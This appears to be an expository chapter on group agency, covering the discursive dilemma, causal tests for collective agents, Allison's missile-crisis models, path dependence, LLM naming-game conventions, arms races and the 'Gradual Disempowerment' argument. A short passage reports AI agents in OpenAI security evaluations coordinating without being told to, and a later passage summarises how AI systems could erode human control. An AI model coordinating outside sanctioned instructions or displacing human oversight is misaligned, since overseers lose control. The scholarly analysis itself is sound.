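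For such promises to work, Ann and Ben must foresee the kinds of offers that may come and be honest about how much each one matters to them. Once an offer arrives, whoever loses from it must also keep the promise, even though a veto would then serve them better. Two people who trust each other may manage this, but millions of strangers can hardly negotiate such a deal, and they have no obvious way to include people who are not yet born.

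Couples ought to be among the groups most likely to settle on fixed weights for their members' preferences, since the partners know each other well and expect to make many decisions together. In the Canadian evidence, couples' spending depended on which partner had the income. Each couple may still have fixed its weights at the outset, in favour of the partner who earned more at the time, and kept to them ever since. Surveys that compare different couples cannot rule this out. A better test would be to follow the same couples when one partner loses a job and see whether their spending moves towards the other partner's tastes.

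## When an institution behaves like a single agent

Courts, companies and governments, unlike most couples, have written procedures for making decisions. These procedures settle what the group will do when its members disagree, and they usually stay in place when members leave. Institutions are therefore good candidates for *group agents*, collectives whose joint behaviour we can predict well by treating each one as a single agent with its own goals.

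### List and Pettit's account

The best-known account of group agents is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) explains that List counts something as an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both.

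A housing association can meet these conditions. It keeps records of which roofs leak, its rules commit it to keeping the homes dry, and its committee orders repairs. No single member needs to know about every roof or care about all of them. People waiting for a bus may all want it to come, but they aren't an agent because they have no way to form a joint view or act on one.

Fourie also describes an earlier argument by the philosopher Peter French that a company's organisation chart and decision rules combine the intentions and acts of its staff into a decision of the company's own. A payment by the finance director, for example, is the company's act only if she makes it under those rules.

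### The discursive dilemma

List and Pettit treat groups as agents in their own right mainly because of a problem about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a builder owes a customer damages. They agree that he owes damages if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

| Judge | Was the contract valid? | Did he break it? | Does he owe damages? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | yes | yes | yes |
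| Bell | yes | no | no |
| Cole | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but different majorities hold that the contract was valid, that the builder broke it and that he owes nothing. Pettit called this the *discursive dilemma*. It resembles Condorcet's cycle, except that the judges combine opinions about a case instead of preferences.

In 2002 List and Pettit proved a theorem similar to Arrow's. Suppose a voting method accepts any combination of opinions from members who are each consistent, treats all members alike, and settles each question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. Such a method cannot guarantee consistent answers to connected questions like these.

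The court cannot follow the majority on every question and stay consistent. It could vote only on whether the contract was valid and whether the builder broke it, and let the verdict follow. A majority says yes to both, so the builder owes damages. The court's judgements are then consistent, but two of the three judges reject the verdict.

Suppose the court also requires that the customer lost money, and each judge doubts a different one of the three conditions. Each condition then passes by two votes to one, so the court awards damages that all three judges think it should refuse.

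The court could instead vote only on the verdict. The builder would owe nothing, as most judges believe, but the court would have no agreed reason to apply to a similar case next year. It could also vote on any two of the questions and deduce the answer to the third, but the deduced answer is always one that most judges reject. For example, if the judges vote on the verdict and then on the contract, they must conclude that the builder kept to the contract, though two of them think he broke it.

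Groups that make decisions over several months can run into the same problem without noticing. A town council may vote in January to freeze taxes and in March to keep every bus route, then find in May that it can't afford its libraries, although most councillors want to keep them. Closing them would be consistent with the council's earlier decisions but go against the present majority. List and Pettit conclude that to be consistent over time, a group must let its views differ from its members' views on some questions.

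Members can undermine such a procedure, however, by voting for the result they want. When the court votes only on the conditions, Judge Bell can see that her honest vote on the contract will help produce a verdict she thinks is wrong. If she votes instead that the contract is invalid, the builder owes nothing. The procedure therefore gives the court a view of its own only if the judges answer each question honestly.

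### Group goals as shorthand

Many philosophers doubt that groups have goals. Fourie recounts that shortly after the Second World War, H. D. Lewis objected that only individuals can act or be answerable. On his view, statements about what a group does are only shorthand for statements about its members. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a company's actions always originate in its members. He said that people have full intentions because they have conscious minds, while a company has intentions only "as if" it were a person.

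A statement about what an institution wants or holds is often shorthand for what most of its members want or hold. "The tennis club wants new nets" usually means that most of its members want them. But in this case "the court holds that the builder owes damages" can't be shorthand for what most of the judges hold, because most of them hold that the builder doesn't owe damages.

An individualist can still give a longer description in terms of the judges, who cast certain votes after accepting a rule that turns those votes into a verdict. This account is complete, and List and Pettit don't claim that a court contains anything besides its members and the way they are organised. The remaining dispute is whether the shorter description, which treats the court as a single agent, is useful.

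Treating an institution as a single agent is useful when many different sets of people would have produced the same result. A lawyer can often predict a court's ruling from its earlier ones without knowing who will hear the case. If Judge Cole retires and her successor follows precedent, that prediction still works, but one based on Cole's own opinions does not. List makes the stronger claim that social scientists could not make sense of firms, courts and states without treating them as goal-directed agents.

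Velasquez's objection matters more for assigning blame than for prediction, since a company can't feel guilty or go to prison. To predict what a company will do by taking the intentional stance, we only need it to behave as if it had goals. But we also need a way to check whether it does.

### A causal test for group agents

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) propose such a check in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They compare a detailed model of a group with a simpler model in which one rational actor replaces the group. The group counts as an agent if the simpler model correctly predicts how the group responds to *interventions*, or deliberate changes to part of the situation.

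A detailed model of the court would include each judge's opinions and the voting rule. In the simple model, a single actor called "the court" weighs the evidence. Now suppose a new witness saw the customer sign the contract. We can work out how each judge would react, count the votes and write down the verdict. Or we can give the new evidence to the single actor and see what it decides. If both routes lead to the same verdict for every change we consider, the simple model is a valid *abstraction* of the detailed one. In symbols,

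$$P_{M;\,y}\big(\tau(V)\big) = P_{M^{*};\,\omega(y)}\big(V^{*}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the detailed model with variables $V$, and $M^{*}$ is the simple model with variables $V^{*}$. The function $\omega$ translates the change $y$ into the terms of the simple model. The function $\tau$ does the same for outcomes, for example by turning three votes into one verdict. $P$ is the probability of each outcome. If a model allows several stable outcomes, the two sides must match across all of them.

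Jørgensen and colleagues exclude empty goals, such as the constant reward, by requiring that the way an agent chooses changes in at least some circumstances. A thermostat that meets a looser standard would fail this one, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if somebody rewired the heater to blow cold air.

One of their theorems extends this to groups. If none of the parts ever changes how it chooses, as with a hundred ordinary thermostats, the group can't be an agent in this sense, provided the simple model keeps all the information the parts' choices depend on.

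### The actor and the critic

Two parts of a system can jointly pursue a goal that neither has. In a common type of learning program, an *actor* chooses what to do and a *critic* predicts how much reward each choice will bring. The actor's objective is a high prediction from the critic, and the critic's is an accurate prediction. Together they pursue reward, though neither has reward as its objective.

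Suppose a robot can turn left or right and earns a reward of 1 for reaching a charger. Turning left gets it there 30% of the time, and turning right 80% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 for left and 0.8 for right, so the actor turns right. If somebody moves the charger so that turning left succeeds 90% of the time, the critic raises its prediction for left to 0.9 and the actor turns left. Together, the actor and critic respond as a single agent would if it wanted the reward.

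This solves a puzzle from earlier research. A standard method for finding what an agent has an incentive to influence suggested that neither the actor nor the critic had an incentive to influence the robot's surroundings, although the system as a whole plainly seemed to have one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues had proposed representing the system as one agent but had not justified it. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this representation is a valid abstraction.

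The proof covers a single decision by a critic that has already adjusted perfectly. While a real critic is still learning where the charger has gone, the robot will keep turning the wrong way. The simple model also leaves out the critic, so it can predict what happens when somebody moves the charger, but not when somebody tampers with the critic to make it always favour left. As with the marble and the mouse, whether the pair is one agent depends on which disturbances we include.

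Sharing a goal is not enough to make two agents into one. In an example from Jørgensen and colleagues, two players each get 2 if they both make one choice, 1 if they both make the other, and nothing if they choose differently. The players could be two friends who have lost their phones and want to meet, preferably in the park but otherwise in a café. If each goes where he expects the other to be, they may both end up in the café, because neither would gain by going to the park alone. A single agent in control of both friends would always choose the park. If each friend chooses assuming that the other will follow, both pick the park, and the single-agent model fits.

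### Five countries and three ways of voting

The same researchers used a simulation to ask when we can treat a country as an agent. They created five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens, 99 in the smallest and 412 in the largest. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

$$U = a\,q - b\,q^2 - d\,Q^2$$

where $q$ is the country's own pollution and $Q$ is the total for all five. The citizen gains from polluting (at rate $a$), gains less as the country pollutes more ($b$) and suffers from the world's pollution ($d$). The researchers then lowered $a$ for various citizens, as a tax or a campaign might, and recalculated the votes.

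They tried three voting methods. Under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, and payments give them a reason to report honestly. The country then chooses the level that gives its citizens the highest total utility. Under *median voting*, it chooses the middle citizen's preferred level. Under a *random dictator*, it picks a citizen at random and chooses the level that person prefers.

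A country of three people shows the difference. Leaving other countries aside, suppose its citizens' ideal levels of pollution are 1, 2 and 6, and each citizen's utility falls equally fast on either side of their ideal. A campaign then persuades the citizen who wants 6 to want 3 instead.

| Voting method | Level before the campaign | Level after the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| VCG | 3 | 2 |
| Median | 2 | 2 |
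| Random dictator | 1, 2 or 6 | 1, 2 or 3 |

Under VCG, the country behaves like one person whose ideal is the average of its citizens' ideals. Under median voting, it behaves like its middle citizen. Under a random dictator, it behaves like whichever citizen is drawn, so its ideal can change with each draw.

In the full simulation, Jørgensen and colleagues gave each country a utility function of the same form as a citizen's. They trained a neural network on 1,000 sets of interventions to predict how changes in citizens' preferences would alter their country's preferences. Then they used the five imaginary national agents to predict pollution after 500 new sets of interventions. A baseline always predicted the pollution levels that countries would choose without intervention.

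| Voting method | Error of the baseline | Error with countries as agents | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95.0% |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | −9.3% |

The errors are averages, added up over the five countries. A sum of utilities of this form has the same form, so a country under VCG is exactly equivalent to one agent, and the VCG result confirms this. The small remaining error comes from estimating that agent's preferences. The median voting result is more interesting, because nothing guaranteed that a single agent would fit so well.

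Countries under the random dictator can still have goals, even though the rule scores poorly. Once a citizen is drawn, the country does exactly what that citizen wants, so an observer who knew who had been drawn could predict the result. Without that knowledge, prediction is hard because the goal changes with every draw, like the meeting place of the adviser who taught in three buildings.

The percentages also depend on a weak baseline, which assumes nothing ever changes and so is easy to beat when something has changed. A fairer comparison would be with a second neural network, trained on the same 1,000 examples to predict pollution directly, without modelling nations as agents. If that network did as well, the assumption of agency would have added little.

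The simulation also greatly simplifies politics. All citizens have the same kind of utility function, with parameters drawn at random from narrow ranges, and they always reach a Nash equilibrium. The interventions change only how much people gain from their own country's pollution. The researchers assume that a country's relative concern about global pollution stays fixed, which they know holds only for VCG. They say they put simplicity ahead of realism and offer the simulation as a proof of concept. It has no parties, ministries or treaties, which account for much of what real governments do.

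### The Cuban missile crisis

Political scientists can't alter the preferences of a real population 1,500 times and record what its government does, so they have to compare explanations of events that happened once. The most famous comparison is Graham Allison's study of the Cuban missile crisis, published as an article in 1969 and expanded into the book *Essence of Decision* in 1971.

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles after Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

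Allison explained these events in three ways. His *rational actor* model treats each government as one person who compares the options and picks the best. On this view, Kennedy chose a blockade because it was firmer than a protest, less dangerous than an air strike, and left the next move to Khrushchev. This model fits much of the crisis. Soviet ships turned back from the blockade, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles once the terms were good enough.

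The model does not easily explain how the Soviet forces built the missile sites. They shipped the missiles in great secrecy, but laid out the sites in the same pattern as at home and failed to camouflage them, so American analysts could recognise them in aerial photographs. One person who wanted to keep the missiles secret would be unlikely to have hidden the shipments and left the sites exposed. Under Allison's *organisational process* model, this happened because different organisations handled the shipping and the construction, and the builders followed their usual procedures, which had never required them to hide a site inside the Soviet Union.

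Graham Allison's *governmental politics* model treats decisions as the result of bargaining between officials who want different things. During the Cuban missile crisis, the American military chiefs favoured an air strike, while President Kennedy's brother Robert and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, came to favour a blockade. The policy depended on who took part in the discussions and whom the president trusted. The political scientist Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that the model underrates the president's power, because he appoints many of these officials and can overrule them.

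The three models are mostly useful for different questions, so we don't have to choose one. Treating the Soviet Union as a single agent works fairly well for predicting whether it would keep its missiles in Cuba, but badly for predicting how its engineers would arrange them. How well a single-agent model works therefore depends on how detailed the question is, as it did when we asked whether a mouse wanted food or a particular piece of cheddar.

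Choosing the wrong level of analysis can be dangerous. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without permission from Moscow. Anyone in Washington who saw the Soviet Union as a single agent would naturally have taken this for a deliberate escalation by Khrushchev.

The rational actor model is also too easy to fit after the event. Analysts explained the missiles as a defence of Cuba, a cheap way to catch up with American nuclear forces and a bargaining chip, among other things. Allison warned that an imaginative analyst can always write down many objectives that a given pattern of behaviour would maximise. Rohin Shah's twitching robot illustrates the same problem, and here too analysts can address it by looking for a response that one goal predicts and the others don't. For instance, a government that only wanted a bargaining chip should have been willing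 to trade it early.

### Ranking institutions by coherence

Case studies can't show whether institutions are generally more or less like single agents than people are. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to compare them directly in a small survey. He asked four acquaintances to list well-known AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and human institutions. He set aside some fictional characters, which left 60 entities. Five people then ranked all the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. In all, 14 people took part, because one person did two of these jobs.

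Among institutions, as among living creatures and AI models, the entities that one group judged more intelligent tended to be those that the other group judged less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory is that cleverer things pursue their goals less consistently. He had expected this result but did not tell the participants.

He calls the survey a pilot study and lists many of its faults. The participants all knew him, and all had a doctorate or were working towards one. They largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not have been judging the same thing. At least one ranked every institution as more intelligent than every individual because institutions consist of people. Clever things may also seem incoherent to us because we understand fewer of their reasons. For example, a large charity could look muddled to an outsider who doesn't know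 its plans.

The question about coherence combined three criteria: how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. An entity can do well on one and poorly on another. A university that teaches, runs a hospital and lets out conference rooms has no single simple aim, yet its departments may hardly interfere with one another. A small political party may have one aim and still spend all its time on internal feuds.

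In the discussion of *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, a post that criticises later work on the same theory, one commenter agrees that Google is more capable but less coherent than when it had fewer than ten employees. Another replies that more intelligent systems can handle a larger collection of loosely related goals, so a low score on the "single goal" part of the question is unsurprising.

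In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub thinks Sohl-Dickstein's arguments are too weak to support their conclusions, and that it is more useful to ask how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Sohl-Dickstein similarly allows that a growing company may waste a larger share of its effort and still achieve more, because its total effort is so much larger.

He also suggests a less subjective measure for organisations, the fraction of their money, time or staff used for things unconnected with their mission. That would be an improvement, though someone would have to decide what counts as unconnected. A charity's fundraising dinner could be seen as part of its mission or a distraction from it, and the charity's score could depend heavily on that decision.

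### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Sohl-Dickstein and others later replaced opinions with measurements, but only for AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same questions many times and divided their errors into two parts. *Bias* is the error in a model's average answer, and *variance* is the scatter of its answers around that average:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

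Suppose the right answer is 10, and a model answers 11 half the time and 13 the other half. Its average answer is 12, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 1, so the total error is 5. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 20% here. A model that always answered 12 would score 0%, and one that answered 7 and 13 equally often would score 100%.

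Researchers tested AI models from 2025 on science questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from inconsistency. This was partly because harder questions take longer, but longer attempts were more inconsistent even when the researchers compared answers to the same question. Within one family of models, larger ones made more consistent errors on easy questions and tended to make less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy.

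The critical post points out that this measure ignores the size of the errors. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance would count as very incoherent, even if it almost always achieved its goal. A broken model that always gave the same wrong answer would count as perfectly coherent. In the discussion, the researchers concede that "coherence" was a confusing name for their measure, and one of them suggests "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defend the finding about longer reasoning as very robust.

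In one of their experiments, averaging several answers from the same model reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers but left the bias unchanged. Averaging can help an appointments panel in the same way. If the interviewers' errors are random and independent, the panel's average will be steadier than any one member's judgement. If they all overrate confident talkers, a larger panel will overrate them more reliably, and from outside it will look as though the institution wanted confident talkers.

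Nobody has made comparable measurements for the institutions in the survey, and doing so would be difficult. Hägele and colleagues could ask a model the same question at least 30 times, and they knew the right answer. But a government faces each crisis only once, with the last one in memory, and there is no known correct response to compare its decision with.

### Coordination without a decision procedure

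AI agents now raise the question of group agency outside philosophy. In July 2026, during security evaluations at OpenAI, many AI agents that should have worked independently coordinated without anyone telling them to. Newspapers soon called them a "swarm" and a "hive mind", according to Grinbaum's *The Hermon Moment* (2026).

Coordination alone does not make a group an agent. People walking in both directions along a crowded pavement often sort themselves into lanes by adjusting to one another, but the crowd as a whole has no destination. Grinbaum thinks the AI agents formed something between a statistical aggregate and a corporate agent. The group's membership kept changing, it had no clear boundary or single decision procedure, and nobody could hold it responsible as a body.

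These are good reasons for not treating the agents as a company or a court. They are weaker if we only want to predict what the group will do. A shoal of fish has no decision procedure either, but we may still predict its movements best by treating it as one animal avoiding a predator.

A group of AI agents could also look purposeful without having a purpose of its own. Copies of one AI model with similar instructions will often pursue similar goals, just as the commuters who filled the town centre were all trying to get to work. To test this simpler explanation, investigators could give some of the agents a different task, or remove those doing essential work. If the others carried on with their own tasks, the group would resemble the commuters. If they reorganised to reach the same result, even at the expense of their own tasks, the group would be more like the housing association, which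 finds a new roofer when the old one retires.

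## Why societies without a planner diverge, and why they sometimes converge

No committee runs a whole society the way the housing association's committee looks after its homes. Languages, cities, fashions and most technologies come from millions of people who each attend to their own small part. Some results, such as alphabets and table manners, differ between societies. Others, such as farming and cities, have appeared in places that had no contact with each other.

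### Patterns that nobody chose

In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling published a model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. Anyone can try it with coins on a chessboard, where each coin represents a red or blue household. A household is content if at least a third of its neighbours share its colour. Otherwise it moves to an empty square where it would be content.

A board where the households' colours alternate like the squares would satisfy everyone. Most households would have eight neighbours, four of each colour, and even a household in the corner would share its colour with one neighbour in three. But gaps and irregularities tend to break up this mixture. Suppose a red household has three red neighbours out of eight, or 37.5%. If one of them leaves and a blue household moves in, the share falls to 25%, so the red household leaves too. Its departure makes nearby red households more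 likely to leave, and its arrival elsewhere can make blue households there dissatisfied. The moves usually continue until most households live mainly among their own colour, although none asked for more than a third.

The model shows that mild preferences can be enough to divide a town, but not that they divided any real one. American cities also had property deeds that barred black buyers and banks that refused them loans, and the people responsible wanted segregation.

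If somebody shuffled the coins, they would sort by colour again, so the pattern has the same thin kind of persistence as the population of defectors. Separate runs converge on segregation, but the red and blue areas would probably end up in different places.

### An urn with two balls

The simplest model of path dependence uses an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball without looking, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times.

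The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. After two draws there are four balls, and the urn is equally likely to hold one, two or three red ones. The same is true at every later stage. The probability of any particular sequence of $n$ draws that contains $k$ reds is

$$\frac{k!\,(n-k)!}{(n+1)!}$$

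where $k!$ means the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$. There are $n!/(k!\,(n-k)!)$ such sequences. Multiplying the two gives $1/(n+1)$ whatever $k$ is, so every number of reds is equally likely. In the long run, the share of red balls settles down, and it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1.

Coin tosses are independent, and in 1,000 tosses of a fair coin the share of heads falls between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time. When the urn holds 1,000 balls, the share of red falls in that range only about 6% of the time. The early draws matter most, because a ball added later, among thousands, barely changes the share. If the first ball drawn is red, red ends up in the majority 75% of the time, and if the first three are red, 94% of the time.

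Nothing holds the settled urn at, say, 80% red, though someone who saw only the settled urn might think so. They could check by adding blue balls until the colours were equal, which would take 6,000 if the urn held 10,000 balls. The share of red would then stay close to 50%, with no tendency to return to 80%.

### Competing technologies and the QWERTY keyboard

The economist Brian Arthur argued in the 1980s that markets can behave in a similar way when a product becomes more useful as more people buy it. Suppose buyers arrive one at a time and choose between two video recorders, A and B. Half the buyers would pay £3.50 more for A than for B if both were equally common, and the other half would pay £3.50 more for B. Each sale adds £1 to that machine's value for later buyers, because shops then stock more films for it.

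At first, everyone buys the machine they like. Once A is four sales ahead, its lead is worth £4 to each new buyer, so even people who prefer B are better off buying A, and every later buyer does. If the two kinds of buyer arrive at random, it takes 16 buyers on average for one machine to get four sales ahead, and either machine is equally likely to do so. The urn can settle at any mixture, but this market ends with a single winner. Each buyer gets what is best for them at the time, and none is trying to choose a standard for everybody else.

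Arthur pointed out that the winner may be the worse technology in the long run, since early buyers have no reason to consider what later buyers will need. In 1985 the historian Paul David gave the example of the QWERTY keyboard. Offices bought typewriters with this early layout because typists knew it, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. David cited wartime US Navy tests in which typists who switched to August Dvorak's rival layout improved so quickly that the retraining paid for itself within days.

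Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in 1990. They argued that the Navy's tests were poorly designed and that Dvorak, who held the patent on his keyboard, may have been involved in them. They preferred a 1956 government study, in which typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained less than those who practised more on QWERTY. Dvorak's supporters have criticised that study too.

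The dispute is mainly about whether QWERTY was a costly mistake, but path dependence doesn't require one. If several layouts work about equally well, early events can decide which one everybody uses, and nobody loses much by it. French typists use a slightly different layout, AZERTY, for reasons that have little to do with what makes French easier to type.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

Sociologists have rerun a small market for songs, which nobody can do with the history of the typewriter. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market*, let 14,341 people download any of 48 unfamiliar songs from a website. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each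 song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

The researchers measured a song's *unpredictability* by comparing its share of downloads in every pair of worlds and averaging the differences:

$$u_i = \frac{1}{\binom{R}{2}}\sum_{j<k} |m_{i,j} - m_{i,k}|$$

Here $m_{i,j}$ is the share that song $i$ won in world $j$, $R$ is the number of worlds and $\binom{R}{2}$ is the number of pairs of worlds. For example, if a song won 1%, 3% and 7% of downloads in three worlds, its shares would differ by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points, so its score would be the average, 4 points. A song that won the same share in every world would score zero.

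Success was less predictable and more unequal when people could see each other's choices. Both effects grew when the site made popularity more prominent by listing songs in order of downloads. Watts later described the song "Lockdown", which ranked 26th of the 48 among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another.

Unlike the colours in the urn, the songs differed in quality, which limited the possible outcomes. Salganik and colleagues report that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost anything could happen to the rest. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 2,930 people whose backgrounds and tastes were rather different.

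*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a further experiment, which applied something close to the test of disturbance. Researchers showed participants false download counts that made the least popular songs appear to be the most popular. For most songs, the false ranking gradually became true, but the very best songs tended to recover. An observer could reasonably say that this market tends to make the best songs successful, but not that it aims at any particular ranking of the rest.

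### Conventions among language models

Populations of AI models can also settle on a shared convention. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024; journal version 2025) reports experiments in which groups of language models played a "naming game". In each round, two members each picked a name from a list, gaining points if the names matched and losing points if they didn't. Each model saw only its own recent rounds, but the groups still converged on a single name.

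If the models had no bias towards either of two names, each name should win about half the runs, much as each video recorder should. The researchers ran the game 40 times for each of four pairs of names.

| Names on offer | Usual winner | Runs won out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Q and M | M | 40 |
| X and Y | X | 40 |
| Alice and Bob | Alice | 40 |
| F and J | F | 24 |

Luck could easily explain the result for F and J, but not the other three results. Forty tosses of a fair coin come out at least as uneven as the F and J result about a quarter of the time. M won in all 40 histories, although nobody had planned for it to win and it is no more useful than Q.

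The researchers found that a group of models could strongly favour one name even when its members, tested alone, chose evenly. A slight difference in how the models react to a failed match could cause this bias, because it would affect every round. A small shared habit would be enough to explain 40 identical endings, so an observer should be careful about inferring a goal or a planner from them.

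In most of the models tested, a group that had agreed on a name kept it. A minority that always used the other name could overturn the convention if it was large enough, and it had to be larger when the group favoured the established name. Human groups may have habits that work similarly, but these experiments used copies of one model at a time, and copies share habits far more closely than people do.

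### Inventions made more than once

Human societies have also converged without a planner or a shared habit. In 1876 Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace each arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such "multiples" with Elinor Barber and argued in 1961 that they are the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries that seem to be one person's would also have been made by others if the news had not reached them in time.

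The historian Derek de Solla Price showed that chance could produce a similar pattern. He imagined 1,000 apples on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people, each reaching for one apple at random. On average, 368 apples would go untouched and 368 would attract one hand. The rest would attract two or more, as in the table.

| Number of people | Apples they would reach for | Discoveries in Merton's collection |
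|---|---|---|
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The match is close except in the last row, which suggests that we can explain most multiples without assuming that each discovery was bound to happen when it did. Still, people could make the same discovery at the same time only because they were drawing on the same knowledge. Bell and Gray both knew about the telegraph and electromagnets, and Darwin and Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population. Their discoveries were no more independent than similar traits in animals that inherited the same genes.

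Older inventions are better evidence, because oceans separated the inventors. People in the Americas began farming, built cities and invented writing without help from Eurasia. That is closer to a replay of history than anything in modern science. However, it is evidence that broad types of invention recur, and little evidence that the details do. Maya writing does not look like Mesopotamian writing, and the Maya built large cities without carts or draught animals.

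### One scale of social complexity

In 2018 Peter Turchin and colleagues tried to measure how far societies had followed the same course. They used Seshat, a database of historical and archaeological records, to compare 414 societies from 30 regions over about 10,000 years. They combined 51 variables into nine measures, including population, territory, levels of government, writing and money. A single statistical dimension accounted for about three quarters of the variation across the nine measures.

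According to Turchin and colleagues, someone who knows how large a past society was can make a good guess about whether it had officials, roads and written records, wherever it was. A clothes size similarly predicts a good deal about a person's other measurements, because people with long arms usually also have long legs and big feet.

Some of this agreement comes from the choice of measures. A society with a huge population will almost inevitably have a large territory or a large capital, so these measures would rise together even if every society had developed differently. Jaeweon Shin and colleagues looked at the same data in 2020 and thought that one dimension missed an important pattern, because societies seemed to grow first, then develop writing, money and other ways of handling information, and only then grow much larger.

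Historians have also questioned how well patchy records can be turned into numbers. Another Seshat study, on belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, was retracted in 2021 after critics showed that its main result depended on treating missing evidence as evidence that people lacked the belief. The retraction is a reason for caution about early societies that left no writing, but it doesn't refute the 2018 study, which asked a different question.

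Even if the single scale is real, societies may not be trying to move up it. Large states have collapsed many times. A later study by Turchin's group found that farming and new military technology were the best predictors of growing complexity. This suggests that complexity can grow without a shared aim, since large, well-organised states can conquer or frighten their neighbours, who then have to organise in a similar way or disappear.

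### Whether science draws societies further in

Science might lead to stronger convergence in future. A society that learns some chemistry can make better instruments, which help it to learn more chemistry. If each discovery makes others easier, societies that begin science should keep doing more of it unless something stops them, such as self-destruction or a world government that forbids research. Because nature is the same everywhere, they should also end up with much the same science. Two distant civilisations might agree about the mass of the electron but have very different ethics and music.

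The part about content is convincing. Chemists who had never heard of each other would still find the same elements. The claim that societies are drawn towards science is harder to support, because modern science took off only once and then spread by contact. Scholars in medieval Baghdad and Song China made great advances, but no comparable take-off followed. In the terms Kulveit and Hadshar use for biology, the basin may be narrower than it looks to people already in it. Research can also become harder as easy discoveries run out. Economists estimated in 2020 that the steady doubling of the number of components on a computer chip required about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Hiring more researchers has kept up the pace, but this could not continue for ever with humans alone.

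### How competition leads to results nobody wants

Societies may also converge because each must keep up with the others. Suppose two neighbouring countries would each be content to spend £10 billion a year on weapons if the other had none. Each adds 80% of what its rival spent the year before:

$$x_{t+1} = 10 + 0.8\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = 10 + 0.8\,x_t$$

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson studied arms races with similar equations in the 1930s. If both countries start at £10 billion, they spend £18 billion each the next year, then £24.4 billion and then about £29.5 billion. Spending levels off at £50 billion each, £40 billion a year more than at the start, and neither country has become stronger relative to the other.

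If both started at £90 billion, they would come down to £50 billion. The pair is therefore persistent and reaches the same end from different starting points, although neither government wants it. If each matched its rival's spending in full, spending would never level off. Neither country can safely cut its budget alone, but a treaty binding both could bring them back to £10 billion.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that similar pressures could take control of civilisation away from people without any AI system plotting to do so. They observe that economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because they depend on people. Someone who wants a cup of coffee can usually buy one because farmers, drivers and baristas, working mostly for their own benefit, supply it. The buyer has money mainly because she does useful work too. In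 the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

If AI could do almost any job better and more cheaply, this connection would weaken. A firm that kept careful human oversight would make slower and costlier decisions than its rivals, and might go out of business. People would have less reason to learn skills that machines were about to take over, which would make them depend on the machines even more. States funded by taxes on AI companies would depend less on their citizens' work and consent. Ideas that ruin their followers have tended to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading such ideas without human followers.

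Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible results. In the milder one, people remain rich but control less and less of what happens. In the worse one, they can no longer afford land, energy or food because AI systems use them more profitably. Each step towards either result might be a sensible response to what others were doing, as each rise in military spending was.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that this argument leaves out people's ability to react. He thinks the scenario includes feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows them down, whereas he expects conflict, organised resistance and sudden changes of direction. People also respond to what they think is coming, as when customers empty a sound bank because they expect it to fail. He therefore suggests that fear of advanced AI could disrupt society before the technology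 does. He takes from the historian Alex Roland the idea that people decide whether to pursue the possibilities technology creates.

The history of child labour in Britain gives this objection some support. If one cotton mill had stopped employing young children, it would have had higher costs than its competitors. Parliament restricted child labour in all the mills in 1833, so complying no longer put a mill at a disadvantage. Competitive pressure on each firm does not make an outcome inevitable if a government can impose the same rule on all of them.

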